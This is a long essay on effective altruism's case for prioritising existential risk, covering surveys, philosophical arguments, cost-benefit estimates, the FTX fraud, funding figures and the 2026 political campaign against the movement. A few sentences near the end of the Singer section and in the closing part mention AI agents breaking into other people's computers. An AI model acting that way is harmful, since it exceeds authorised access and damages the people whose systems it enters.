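Nobody has a full list of effective altruists, so the survey could not use a random sample. It mostly reached people who follow the movement's own media, who may hold its usual ideas more firmly than casual donors do. Respondents were also 71 per cent male, and the men leaned towards consequentialism more than the women did.

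Professional philosophers are far less consequentialist. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results* from 2020, 31 per cent of 1,741 philosophers accepted consequentialism or leaned towards it. Deontology got 32 per cent, and virtue ethics, which starts from good character rather than rules or outcomes, got 37 per cent. Philosophers could choose more than one theory, and only 21 per cent chose consequentialism alone. Differences between the two questionnaires might explain a few points of the gap between 31 and 81 per cent, but hardly all of it.

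But consequentialism does not by itself make people put extinction first. Four-fifths of the respondents to the same 2019 survey were consequentialists. Global poverty still received the most "top priority" answers, followed by climate change and then AI risk, according to Rethink Priorities' *EAS2019 Cause Prioritization*.

By 2024 AI had caught up. In *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, Pedersen and Moss (2025) had about 1,850 people rate each cause on a five-point scale, from no resources to top priority.

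| Cause | Top priority | Top or near-top priority |
|---|---|---|
| AI risks | 35% | about 70% |
| Global health and poverty | 30% | about 70% |
| Biosecurity | 15% | 62% |
| Animal welfare | 21% | about 55% |

Pedersen and Moss also asked whether people agreed with some ideas common in EA. Those who thought that effects on the very long-term future matter most tended to rate AI highly. So did those who were roughly neutral about risk, meaning they would accept a high chance of achieving nothing if the expected value was good enough. Both associations were moderate, and both beliefs had little association with ratings of biosecurity or nuclear security.

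People therefore seem to support AI safety and biosecurity for different reasons. An ordinary fear of pandemics is enough to make someone support biosecurity, whatever they think about the far future. But part of the difference may be statistical. Nearly half of the respondents gave biosecurity the same near-top rating, which leaves less variation for any belief to explain.

Earlier surveys had obscured this difference because researchers combined AI, biosecurity and nuclear risk into one longtermist score. *EA Survey*, a report on previous rounds, found that the same ideas predicted support for longtermist causes quite well.

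One reader of the 2024 results asked why anyone would call AI a longtermist cause when many effective altruists expect trouble within ten years. The reply was that people who rated AI highly also gave almost twice as large a share of EA's resources to the longtermist category. This is weak evidence that concern about AI is longtermist, because the category was labelled "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)". Someone who worried about AI only because of the risk to people now alive would have had to put it there too.

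The link between prioritising AI and agreeing with longtermism is better evidence, but it doesn't show which belief came first. As Ballan summarises in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, involvement in the movement predicted people's priorities better than anything else. Highly involved respondents gave 39 per cent of resources to longtermist causes, compared with 30 per cent among the less involved. They may have adopted longtermism and become worried about AI at the same time.

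### Debts to the past and a civilisation's virtues

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord tried to give people who aren't utilitarians reasons to care about extinction. Some of these reasons concern the past. About 10,000 generations have handed down knowledge, institutions and art, each adding to what it received. People can't return this benefit to the dead, but they can pass it on, and Ord borrows Edmund Burke's idea of a partnership between the generations. Some of humanity's projects, such as ending war and understanding the universe, take longer than one generation's lifetime. If humanity died out, nobody could finish them or make amends for past wrongs.

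Unlike an appeal to present lives, this argument applies even if everyone peacefully chose to have no children, as in Sidgwick's example. Nobody would die early, but the last generation would still break the chain. It is hard to say how much that matters. Someone who feels the debt strongly might think it justifies anything from a modest budget for asteroid defence to a country's whole income.

Ord also asks readers to think of humanity as a single agent with virtues and vices. He thinks it is imprudent to take large risks for small gains, and impatient to favour one generation over all later ones. He points out that people spend more on ice cream, about $60 billion in 2018, than on preventing existential catastrophes. The body that supports the Biological Weapons Convention had a budget about half the running cost of an average McDonald's.

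The comparisons are embarrassing, but they persuade only someone who already has a view about the risks. Whether a household is imprudent to spend more on ice cream than on flood insurance depends on whether it lives beside a river or on a hill. Ord leaves open whether a civilisation's virtues matter in their own right or are just a useful way to diagnose its mistakes. Even if humanity as a whole is reckless, an individual donor who buys mosquito nets isn't showing any vice.

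### The paralysis argument

MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The paralysis argument*, try something more aggressive. They argue that deontologists' own rules against harm push them towards the far future, by these steps:

1. As in Parfit's non-identity problem, even trivial acts change who is born. A drive to the supermarket, for instance, slightly delays other people and alters when some of them conceive.
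2. The people born as a result will cause some fatal accidents and prevent others, and so will their descendants. Over the centuries, one drive may lead to thousands of deaths and prevent about as many.
3. Deontologists usually hold that the reason not to harm someone is stronger than the reason to do somebody else an equal amount of good.
4. The expected deaths therefore outweigh the expected rescues, and the driver should have stayed at home.

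If causing a death counts twice as much as preventing one, a drive that leads to 1,000 deaths and prevents 1,000 others scores 1,000 − 2,000 = −1,000. Nearly everything else people do has similar effects, so by this reasoning they should do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen mention, but do not recommend, the Jain practice of sitting motionless until one starves.

They think the most promising way out is to look for acts that do much more good than harm in expectation. On the invented figures, a drive would be acceptable if it prevented more than 2,000 deaths for every 1,000 it caused. Driving to buy milk doesn't do that, but work to improve the very long-term future might. A deontologist who takes this way out therefore has a demanding duty to help future generations.

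Most readers will suspect an error earlier in the argument, because a person who drives to the shops does not seem to have killed a stranger three centuries later. *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, a post on the EA Forum, objects that changing the timing of a conception does not cause a birth in the sense that matters for rules against harm. A woman's schoolteacher may have affected when she later had a child, but didn't cause the child's existence. If that is right, the driver has harmed nobody. MacAskill and Mogensen reply to several similar objections, including that people aren't responsible for harms that come about through others' free choices. Their argument challenges deontologists to define exactly what counts as doing harm, but it is a weak reason to fund AI safety.

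### The cost-benefit case from present lives

A simpler argument needs no theory about the unborn. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the test that American agencies already use for road safety and pollution. The agencies put a price on small reductions in the risk of death by finding out what people will pay for them. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average, a figure economists call the value of a statistical life.

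A programme that reduced the risk of death for each of 330 million Americans by 0.1 percentage points would save 330,000 lives in expectation. At $10 million per life, that is worth $3.3 trillion, so the government could spend up to that much and still break even.

Shulman and Thornley use more cautious figures. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, out of a population of less than 9 billion. Cutting the chance of such an event by 0.1 percentage points therefore reduces each American's risk of dying in one by only about 0.055 points. They also use a lower value for a life, and assume that the government pays immediately but the whole benefit arrives ten years later, discounted at 7 per cent a year.

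| | Round figures | Shulman and Thornley |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in each American's risk of death | 0.1 points | 0.055 points |
| Expected American lives saved | 330,000 | 181,500 |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $7 million |
| Total value | $3.3 trillion | $1.27 trillion |
| Value if the benefit comes in ten years | $1.7 trillion | $646 billion |

They estimate that a decade of work on pandemics, nuclear war and AI would cost less than $400 billion. About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive. Those years alone are worth $517 billion, so the work passes the test.

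The doubtful figure is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. Using Ord's estimates, Shulman and Thornley put the chance of a global catastrophe in the next decade at about 1.85 per cent, so the programme would have to remove about a twentieth of the risk. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were less worried. Their probability for an event that kills 5 billion people falls between the 9 per cent they gave a catastrophe by 2100 and the 1 per cent they gave extinction, which implies a risk of 0.13 to 1.2 per cent a decade. At the bottom of that range, the programme would have to remove more than three-quarters of the risk, which nobody should expect.

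Most of Shulman and Thornley's budget could be justified without forecasts about events that have never happened. Well over 90 per cent of the spending they itemise is for biosecurity, at roughly $30 billion a year. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century, a risk of 1 per cent a year. Reducing that risk by a fifth is worth $32 billion a year, so the biosecurity spending could pay for itself by preventing ordinary pandemics. The AI spending does depend on forecasts about unprecedented events, but at up to $10 billion over the decade it is a small part of the total.

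Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also conclude that even a low risk of extinction from AI justifies large spending on safety. But their argument is closer to utilitarianism, because they imagine a planner who maximises humanity's total welfare over time. Someone who refuses to add up welfare has no reason to adopt that goal.

### Where it stops short of longtermism

Cost-benefit analysis sets a limit on spending. On their cautious figures, Shulman and Thornley would reject a $1 trillion programme that reduced the risk by 0.1 percentage points if the United States paid for it alone, though a group of countries might share the cost.

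A strong longtermist would have reason to go further. If the Earth will hold 10¹⁴ future people, the lowest of Greaves and MacAskill's three estimates, then reducing the risk of extinction by one in a billion saves 100,000 of them in expectation. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $1 trillion. A government that followed this reasoning would cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would vote it out. Shulman and Thornley call this "overshoot".

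Ord disagreed with them about the overshoot. He argued that a person can care equally about people in every century and still think there are limits to what a government may demand of its citizens. He had suggested that the world might eventually spend 1 per cent of its income on existential risk, which is far from ruinous. They replied that an official can use cost-benefit analysis, but not such limits, however sensible, to work out how large a reduction in risk $1 billion has to buy.

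The two approaches would also lead to different spending. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5 per cent, but the chance that nuclear war will cause an existential catastrophe at only 0.1 per cent. Preventing nuclear war is therefore a better investment for someone who counts present lives than for someone who counts future ones. Refuges are a better investment for someone who counts future lives, because a bunker from which a few thousand survivors could rebuild civilisation might save humanity's future but would save almost none of the people alive today.

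Shulman and Thornley would let citizens choose to fund refuges through taxes if they cared enough about future generations. If each American paid $5 a year, that would raise $1.65 billion annually. How much people care seems to depend on how they are asked. In a 2019 study that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23 per cent of people thought extinction uniquely bad compared with a disaster that nearly wiped out humanity. The share rose to 50 per cent when researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when researchers also told them to suppose that future life would be much better than today's.

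A further gap is that the whole programme, though an excellent purchase for the US government, is a poor one for an impartial donor who counts only people now alive. Such a donor can save a life for $3,500 with mosquito nets. Counting everyone in the world, cutting the chance of losing 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points would save an expected 5 million lives. At a cost of $400 billion, that is $80,000 per life, about 23 times the price with nets. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic, which would lower the price to $16,000.

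Some parts of it may be much cheaper. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, another EA Forum post, supposes that spending $100 million a year on AI safety for 30 years would remove 1 per cent of a 10 per cent risk. That would save 8 million of the 8 billion people now alive, at $375 each, far less than the nets cost per life. But the 10 per cent is Ord's figure. With the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent, the same work would cost nearly $10,000 per life, more than the nets.

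A reply to the post added that AI safety was a cheaper way to help present people than GiveWell's charities only for about the first $3 billion spent. The case for putting AI safety ahead of malaria without counting future generations therefore depends on a fairly high estimate of the risk and on other donors not having already given too much.

### The contractualist reply

Contractualists hold, roughly, that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that no one could reasonably reject. People can reject a principle because of what it would do to them or to some other individual, but they can't combine many small complaints into one large one. A person who never exists has no complaint, so on this view extinction wrongs nobody merely by preventing future lives.

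Mogensen, who argued in the paralysis paper that deontologists might owe a great deal to the future, has also made a case close to the contractualist one. Southan's *Summary* of Mogensen's paper *Staking our future* explains it with the example of Hiroko, who will be equally content whether or not she has a child. Morally, she may have a mildly happy child or none, and she may decline to have a gloriously happy one. It is then hard to see why it would be wrong to have the mildly happy child when she could have had a different, gloriously happy child instead. The second child would have been better off than the first, but neither has lost anything.

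Mogensen applies this to the far future. Because of the non-identity problem, a better future is better for no one in particular. He concludes that improving the far future is good, and may excuse people from some other duties, but is not required.

Effective altruists can accept much of this. EA, as MacAskill defines it, makes no claims about obligation, so a donor can agree that nobody owes anything to the unborn and still ask which gift does the most good. Mogensen allows that the gloriously happy future would be better, but the donor has to agree with him about that, and Narveson, for one, would not.

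But if only individual complaints matter, as the reply assumes, the risky energy policy in Parfit's example wrongs nobody either, and contractualists need some other way to condemn it.

A catastrophe would also kill people who already exist, each of whom has as strong a complaint as anyone could have, so a contractualist can support preventing one. Choosing between preventing a catastrophe and preventing malaria is harder. Shulman and Thornley's programme reduces each person's risk by about 1 in 1,800, and a contractualist who discounts complaints by their probability may think that a child in much greater danger from malaria has a stronger claim. The number of people at risk, which makes the utilitarian case for preventing a catastrophe so strong, would not strengthen the contractualist case.

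### Crary's objection

In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Alice Crary argues that these debates start in the wrong place. She thinks effective altruists and longtermists share a flawed method that no adjustment to their theories will fix. They try to measure wellbeing from Sidgwick's "point of view of the universe", detached from any particular history or society. In her view, this detachment keeps them from seeing injustice properly. Understanding what is wrong with racial oppression requires knowing how it came about and what keeps it going, and a sum of individual wellbeing leaves that out. She thinks the same method produces the puzzles of population ethics, so the right response is to stop posing them.

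Crary also thinks longtermists are callous about climate change because they rank a disaster that kills billions far below one that kills everybody. Climate change is already killing people, and it does the most harm to those who have long been mistreated. She connects longtermists' preference for remedies that leave the economic system alone, such as cleaner energy, with their need for billionaires' money. If the future is worth as much as they believe, almost any means of protecting it might seem acceptable.

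Some effective altruists answer that nothing in principle stops them from assessing political movements or using the methods of sociologists and historians. Crary rejects this reply on the grounds that they would still be looking for a single detached judgement about what does the most good. She seems to claim too much, because a historian's account of why a country's hospitals neglect the poor can change an estimate of what a grant there will achieve. Still, effective altruists have not done much work of this kind. One reason may be that four-fifths of the movement is consequentialist, according to the survey, and such a movement will tend to ask consequentialist questions.

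Crary's complaint about climate change has some support within the movement. Ord said in 2020 that effective altruists had been strangely neglectful of the subject, and that climate campaigners were among the few people who took the long term seriously. Crary also asks why environmental damage should matter less if, as Ord believes, it makes other disasters more likely. The usual answer is that climate change is less neglected. That gives the next donor a reason to look elsewhere, but it doesn't show that the problem is less serious.

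Most longtermists have some protection against the danger of extreme means. Greaves and MacAskill do not extend their argument to atrocities, and the definition of EA that MacAskill wrote with Pummer forbids violating people's rights for the greater good. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord perils of maximising good*, Ord warns against pursuing any one aim at the expense of everything else. He points out that an ambitious person with a bad character can do enormous harm by taking too many risks or trampling on people, and gives Bankman-Fried's fraud as his example. Crary can fairly reply that such rules work only to the extent that people are willing to follow them when the stakes look astronomical.

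Her objection is weakest against the cost-benefit case. Shulman and Thornley ask what Americans would pay to stay alive, which people can answer without adopting the point of view of the universe. Their calculation is still detached, and willingness to pay has its own bias because rich people can pay more. But a reader who distrusts the whole method could still want the government to stockpile masks.

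### Singer's warning

Peter Singer is a utilitarian and one of EA's main inspirations, yet he objects to putting extinction above everything else. He doubts that people now live at the "hinge of history", a moment that will decide humanity's whole future. Crary quotes him as saying that, if they do, helping people out of poverty and into education is "as likely to move things in the right direction" as almost anything else. The help will have done good even if they don't.

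In 2020, by contrast, Ord put the chance that the present is a hinge of history at about three-quarters. If Ord is right, Singer's claim about education needs more support than he gives it. Educated people may well govern themselves better, but they also design viruses and train AI systems, and schools would not stop an outbreak next year.

The other half of Singer's argument, about doing good anyway, is more persuasive, and it also applies to some work on existential risk. Better masks, cleaner indoor air and early warning of new diseases would save lives in an ordinary pandemic, even if no one ever builds a weapon that could end humanity. A refuge for a few thousand survivors would be wasted if the catastrophe never came, so the argument favours biosecurity over refuges. For AI safety, it depends on the project. Research that stops today's agents from breaking into other people's computers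 is useful now, but a plan for controlling a superintelligence would be useful only if somebody built one.

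## Funding, the FTX collapse and political conflict, 2021 to 2026

Most of the money for work on existential risk has come from a few very rich people. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna pay for most of Coefficient Giving's grants, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund. For a few months in 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried looked likely to outspend them all.

### The FTX Future Fund

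Bankman-Fried was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when he heard about earning to give from MacAskill. He became a trader, founded the trading firm Alameda Research, and in 2019 started FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. He said he had gone into finance to make a fortune he could give away (AFP, 2026).

In February 2022 Bankman-Fried launched the FTX Future Fund to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Beckstead, who had argued for the importance of the far future in his 2013 thesis, ran it, and MacAskill was an adviser. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million, and possibly as much as $1 billion, in its first year. By comparison, Open Philanthropy was then giving about $650 million a year across all its causes.

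The fund tried to spend faster than an ordinary foundation. It held an open call for projects and gave more than 100 people their own budgets for making grants. By the end of June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, received $17.9 million, according to The Stanford Review.

In November 2022 FTX's customers tried to withdraw their money and FTX could not pay, because Alameda had been spending their deposits. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its promised grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, later agreed to return about $27 million. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison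 in March 2024.

### Whether utilitarian reasoning contributed to the fraud

Bankman-Fried argued that a donor should accept a much larger chance of losing everything than a selfish investor should. He reasoned that a second billion dollars adds little to the investor's own comfort, but can help about as many people as the first if it is given away.

In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried about a game with a 51 per cent chance of doubling the world and a 49 per cent chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried was willing, with some caveats, to keep playing. Each round multiplies the expected value by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so after ten rounds it would be about 22 per cent higher, but there would be only about 1 chance in 840 that anything was left.

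Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda and dated Bankman-Fried, testified at his trial that he called himself a utilitarian and didn't think utilitarians could justify rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal". She had pleaded guilty and was cooperating with the prosecutors, so she had an incentive to help their case. But her account fits what he had told Cowen in public.

On the day FTX went bankrupt, MacAskill replied that Bankman-Fried had ignored the movement's own advice. He pointed to passages in his book, in Ord's and in an essay by Karnofsky that warn against breaking ordinary moral rules for the greater good. The definition of effective altruism (EA) that MacAskill wrote with Pummer contains a similar restriction. But *Time* reported in 2023 that former colleagues had warned several of the movement's leaders about Bankman-Fried's conduct years before the collapse, and the movement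 had gone on treating him as a model donor.

He may not have believed much of it himself. When the journalist Kelsey Piper asked him that November whether his talk of ethics had been mostly a front, he agreed that a lot of it was. Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues more broadly in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that Silicon Valley's elite took up the movement because it justified the fortunes and power they already wanted.

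People commit fraud without any moral theory, so nobody can show that Bankman-Fried would have been honest if he had never heard of utilitarianism. If his reasoning was sincere, it contained a mistake that a utilitarian could have corrected. Karnofsky had guessed that ten times the money would do only about twice the good in a cause such as AI risk. On that guess, doubling a fortune does about 23 per cent more good, so a bet with a 51 per cent chance of doubling the fortune and a 49 per cent chance of losing it would reduce the expected good by more than a third. The argument for taking such bets applies to a small donor among many, but not to somebody who hopes to fund most of a field.

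Still, the theory probably made the fraud easier to excuse. A person who thinks theft is wrong only because of its consequences, and who trusts his own estimates of them enough, can talk himself into an exception more easily than someone who thinks theft is simply forbidden.

Some of the gambles paid off. The bankruptcy administrators sold FTX's shares in Anthropic for about $1.3 billion, more than twice what FTX had paid. Most customers were due more than their accounts had been worth in dollars on the day FTX went bankrupt. These lucky results don't excuse Bankman-Fried's recklessness.

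### An institute closes and a funder changes its name

Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom had made existential risk a research subject, on 16 April 2024. The institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in the university's Faculty of Philosophy. It said the faculty had kept it from hiring or raising money since 2020 and then declined to renew the remaining contracts.

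Lack of donors doesn't explain the closure. In 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended up to about £13.4 million for the institute over three years, much of it conditional on the institute finding people to hire. By 2024 the subject no longer depended on the institute, and former members were working at grantmakers, AI companies and other research groups. But the institute had let people work for years on questions that no funder had listed as a priority, and a grantmaker with programmes for AI and biosecurity doesn't automatically offer that freedom.

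Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. For most of its history it had given away Moskovitz and Tuna's money, but it now wanted to advise other donors too, and hoped to multiply the effect of their gifts. Moore (2026) reports in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* that the organisation more than doubled the money it moved from new partners.

### Where the money went in 2025

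Moore, who works for Giving What We Can, collected figures from evaluators and fundraisers that try to direct donations to the most effective charities. Together they moved about $2 billion in 2025, up from about $1.2 billion in 2024. GiveWell's share more than doubled in the year the United States cut its foreign aid, though Moore wasn't sure how much of the increase was due to the cuts.

The first two rows below come directly from Moore's figures. "Everyone else" excludes Coefficient Giving and GiveWell. Climate change and work that is hard to classify make up most of the remainder.

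| | Total | Catastrophic risks | Global health | Animal welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | 50% | 35% | 10% |
| GiveWell | $490 million | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Everyone else | $490 million | 20% | 40% | 10% |
| All together | $2 billion | 30% | 50% | 10% |

About $600 million therefore went to catastrophic risks, of which Coefficient Giving supplied roughly $500 million. Other funders gave about $100 million, much the same as in 2024, so nearly all the growth came from Coefficient Giving. Its priorities have also changed. In 2017 it spent $80 million on catastrophic risks and $118 million on global health. By 2025 it was spending about $500 million and $350 million respectively.

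The Survival and Flourishing Fund is much smaller and more concentrated. It allocated about $34 million to 89 organisations in 2025. Some of them do several kinds of work, so the split is approximate:

- AI received about $29.4 million, or 86 per cent.
- Biosecurity received about $2.6 million, or a little over 7 per cent.
- All other catastrophic risks together received about $161,000, less than half of one per cent.
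- About $2.1 million went to a mixture of other projects, including research on fertility, longevity and mathematics.

The fund used to support a wider range of work, including more on nuclear war and general resilience to disasters. Its narrower focus helps explain why groups such as ALLFED have shrunk while total funding for catastrophic risks has grown.

All these figures have gaps. The organisation-by-organisation data behind Moore's totals are not public, and Moore roughly estimated each cause's share with help from Claude. Several funders, including Macroscopic Ventures and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, didn't share their figures. Moore also counted only gifts to charities that an evaluator or grantmaker of this kind had backed, so the total includes about $180 million of the $300 million that Founders Pledge moved.

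Public grant records are incomplete. Coefficient Giving's database may be missing as much as half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. One tally of published grants seemed to show a steady decline in funding since 2022, until readers supplied figures for funders it had left out.

Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) charges that the movement's money increasingly goes to effective altruists. But half of the 2025 total went to global health, where most of the people who benefit have presumably never heard of the movement. The charge is more plausible for AI safety, where many grantees employ people who came through EA groups. Coefficient Giving also raised its budget for career and fundraising groups from about $10 million to about $30 million in 2026, though $30 million is only about 3 per cent of what it moved in 2025.

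Jacobin also points to Manifund, an EA fundraising body that hired Ellison after she served 14 months in prison for her part in the FTX fraud. As a charity that handles other people's money, Manifund might have foreseen the uproar, even if Ellison deserved a second chance.

### Gifts from Anthropic's staff

Moore expects a "third wave" of donors, many of them people who have become rich through AI companies. Some were giving long before they were rich. Dario Amodei, for example, took Giving What We Can's 10 per cent pledge as a student. Moore warns that nobody knows when the new money will arrive or how much of it will be given according to the movement's principles. But if Anthropic is worth a trillion dollars, gifts of 1 per cent of its shares would come to $10 billion, five times the total in the table above.

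A donor who holds Anthropic shares can give more if the company does well. This creates a conflict of interest when the money supports people who test Anthropic's models or campaign for laws that would bind it, though not when it buys mosquito nets. Even without any pressure, a group that hopes for another grant may soften a report, and donors who sincerely believe in Anthropic's strategy will tend to pick groups that agree with it. Donors could reduce the conflict by selling their shares before giving or by letting an independent fund choose the recipients, though grantees would still know where the money came from.

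David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to President Trump, has already made a version of this complaint. According to World Journal's summary of a Washington Post article, he said that METR, which tests AI models, was too close to Anthropic to be independent. He wants professional auditors to do the work instead of nonprofits. Soon afterwards Anthropic announced that it would form an external evaluation team with the consulting company Accenture. But a consulting company also has a conflict of interest if the business it checks is paying it.

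### The "TESCREAL" criticism

Before the Trump administration took any interest in EA, its best-known critics on the left were Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who had once been a longtermist. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven outlooks that they consider closely related:

- transhumanism;
- Extropianism, the movement whose mailing list Bostrom and Yudkowsky joined in the 1990s;
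- singularitarianism, the expectation that superintelligence will soon transform the world;
- cosmism, which looks forward to people spreading through space and merging with technology;
- rationalism;
- effective altruism;
- longtermism.

In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres traced this bundle to twentieth-century eugenics. They argued that its supporters are racing to build artificial general intelligence to create a utopia, and that the results harm marginalised groups and concentrate power.

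The claim that these groups share origins is partly right. The same people appear in several of them, and some of the early writing about extinction came from Extropians. In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a racist email he had sent to the Extropians' mailing list in 1996. But the origins of an argument don't show whether it is sound. Matheny's cost estimate for asteroid defence doesn't assume that there will be posthumans, and Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit case doesn't even depend on benefits to future generations.

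The acronym also puts people who want to stop AI in the same category as people who want to speed it up. Torres calls their quarrel a "family dispute" that leaves out algorithmic bias, discrimination and the environmental cost of AI. That fairly described much of the debate in 2023, but it doesn't describe Bengio, who came to fear AI through his own research.

Torres separately objects to longtermist ethics, and doesn't think human extinction would be bad in itself if it happened without violence, for instance through falling birth rates. Like Narveson's argument about happy people, this objection challenges the total view directly, and it doesn't depend on any connection between longtermists and the Extropians.

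### The Trump administration's campaign

In November 2025, Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" linked to effective altruists, according to Roytburg (2025). Attacks on the movement became an official campaign in September 2026, after AI companies' staff gave their warnings and Amodei published an essay calling for slower development.

That month the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Its research chief, Emil Michael, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth spoke of "defective altruism" and accused its supporters of trying to force the military into submission.

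Hegseth had in mind a dispute with Anthropic, which in February had refused to lift its restrictions on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that work without human involvement. Trump wrote in a post that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (quoted in Mother Jones, *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained*, 2026).

A memo against the movement then circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy for *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* and found that its author was a political adviser to Trump who worked outside the White House. The adviser accused effective altruists of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living", and named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who had built the movement's network. This overstates their role, since other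 people founded GiveWell and Giving What We Can. Anthropic, however, plays down its obvious ties to the movement. Daniela Amodei has said she doesn't identify with the term "effective altruism", but she is married to Karnofsky.

The administration had practical reasons for the campaign. It feared losing ground to China, and it feared that share prices would fall if AI development slowed. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, suggests that attacking the movement was also a way to discredit wider worries about AI before they led to new laws. If so, it hadn't worked by late September. In a Politico poll, 63 per cent of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

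As part of the campaign, Trump had by early October made an agreement with the heads of AI companies about who should oversee their systems. He then put Sacks and Michael on a new "Super Intelligence Force". Brad Carson, who co-founded a group that advocates for AI rules, replied that Trump's allies were trying to smear anyone who wanted serious regulation, but that public opinion was on the advocates' side.

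The Stanford Review's charge that effective altruists planned the September publicity rests partly on timing. The Wall Street Journal published its interview with Jacob Coxon 18 minutes before he announced his resignation on X. His account was less than a week old, and well-connected campaigners reposted him within 15 minutes. This is decent evidence that Coxon arranged the publicity beforehand, as people who resign in protest often do.

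### Who should have influence

Much of the criticism in 2026 was about the people with power over AI, and would apply even if all their arguments were correct. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir and an ally of Trump, compared concern about AI safety to Marxism-Leninism. ABC Color reports that, in his view, a new vanguard claims special knowledge of the probabilities, much as the old one claimed special knowledge of where history was going, and both conclude that an enlightened few must restrain everybody else.

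Writers on the left also object to concentrated power, but their criticism starts with wealth. Scharpf (2026) writes in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering* that effective altruists didn't invent cost-effective philanthropy. Amy Schiller, a fundraiser and academic, rejects the idea that any way of making money is acceptable if the right people give it away afterwards. In AP's *Peter Singer, a champion of effective altruism, brings his giving movement*, she says that business done on that basis may create the problems that charities then try to solve.

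This concern about influence is reasonable, and Cremer and Kemp raised it from inside the field in 2021. In Moore's figures, a single grantmaker handles about five-sixths of the money for catastrophic risks. But driving effective altruists out would not by itself give the public more say over AI, because company executives, investors and a few officials would still make the decisions. Sankar's comparison also does not fit a campaign for laws very well, because a legislature can reject a law and voters can replace the legislators.

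In AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, says it is good that the movement has no leader or spokesperson, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told". Having no leader makes the movement harder for one person to capture, but it also means that nobody is clearly accountable when something goes badly wrong, as it did with FTX.

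### What is wrong with the arguments

The memo's line about foreigners, shrimp and future people is crude, but it does attack one of effective altruism's ideas, impartiality. Effective altruists send money abroad because it usually saves more lives there, not because they think foreigners matter more than citizens. Someone who thinks a country's citizens should come first has a real disagreement with them. The charge about families is weaker, since EA leaves people free to favour their own families with whatever they don't give away.

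The Economist's editorial, reprinted in the Hindustan Times, tries to separate the two kinds of criticism. It finds the movement "admirable, but dangerous" and complains that its opponents attack the nerds instead of their reasoning. It credits effective altruists with predicting AI's rapid progress and with taking the danger seriously early on. Then it makes three objections to the reasoning:

1. Nobody can estimate effects on billions of people, over long stretches of time, without enormous errors.
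2. Extinction is so bad that, in a crude calculation, even a small chance of it outweighs the needs of people alive today.
3. Adding up the interests of billions makes it easy to forget the dignity and rights of one person.

The first objection is strongest against estimates that depend on galaxies full of digital minds and weakest against the case for stockpiling masks. The second describes strong longtermism well, but not the cost-benefit case. The FTX collapse makes the third hardest to dismiss, because Bankman-Fried's customers were the kind of people whose rights can be overlooked when welfare is added up across a large population.

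The Economist also argues that if reasoning leads to an intolerable conclusion, one of the steps must be wrong. Parfit argued the same about the repugnant conclusion but never found his Theory X. The rule is therefore a good reason to stop before acting on a conclusion, but it is much less help in finding the error.

Peter Singer replied to the administration in two articles. In one, *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026), he writes that the charities GiveWell assesses are expected to save more than 340,000 lives, and contrasts this with the administration's cuts to foreign aid. He also notes that effective altruists warned a decade ago that AI might not follow people's wishes. Those warnings seem more credible after this year's break-ins. Singer's figure for lives saved counters the claim that the movement doesn't care about people, but not objections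 to its influence on AI policy.

Zachary Robinson, who leads the Centre for Effective Altruism, similarly told AFP that AI safety now gets the most emphasis but that global health has received much more money for years. He is broadly right about funding in 2025, when global health received about $1 billion and AI and all other catastrophic risks together received at most $600 million. Coefficient Giving, however, already gives more to catastrophic risks, including AI, than to global health.

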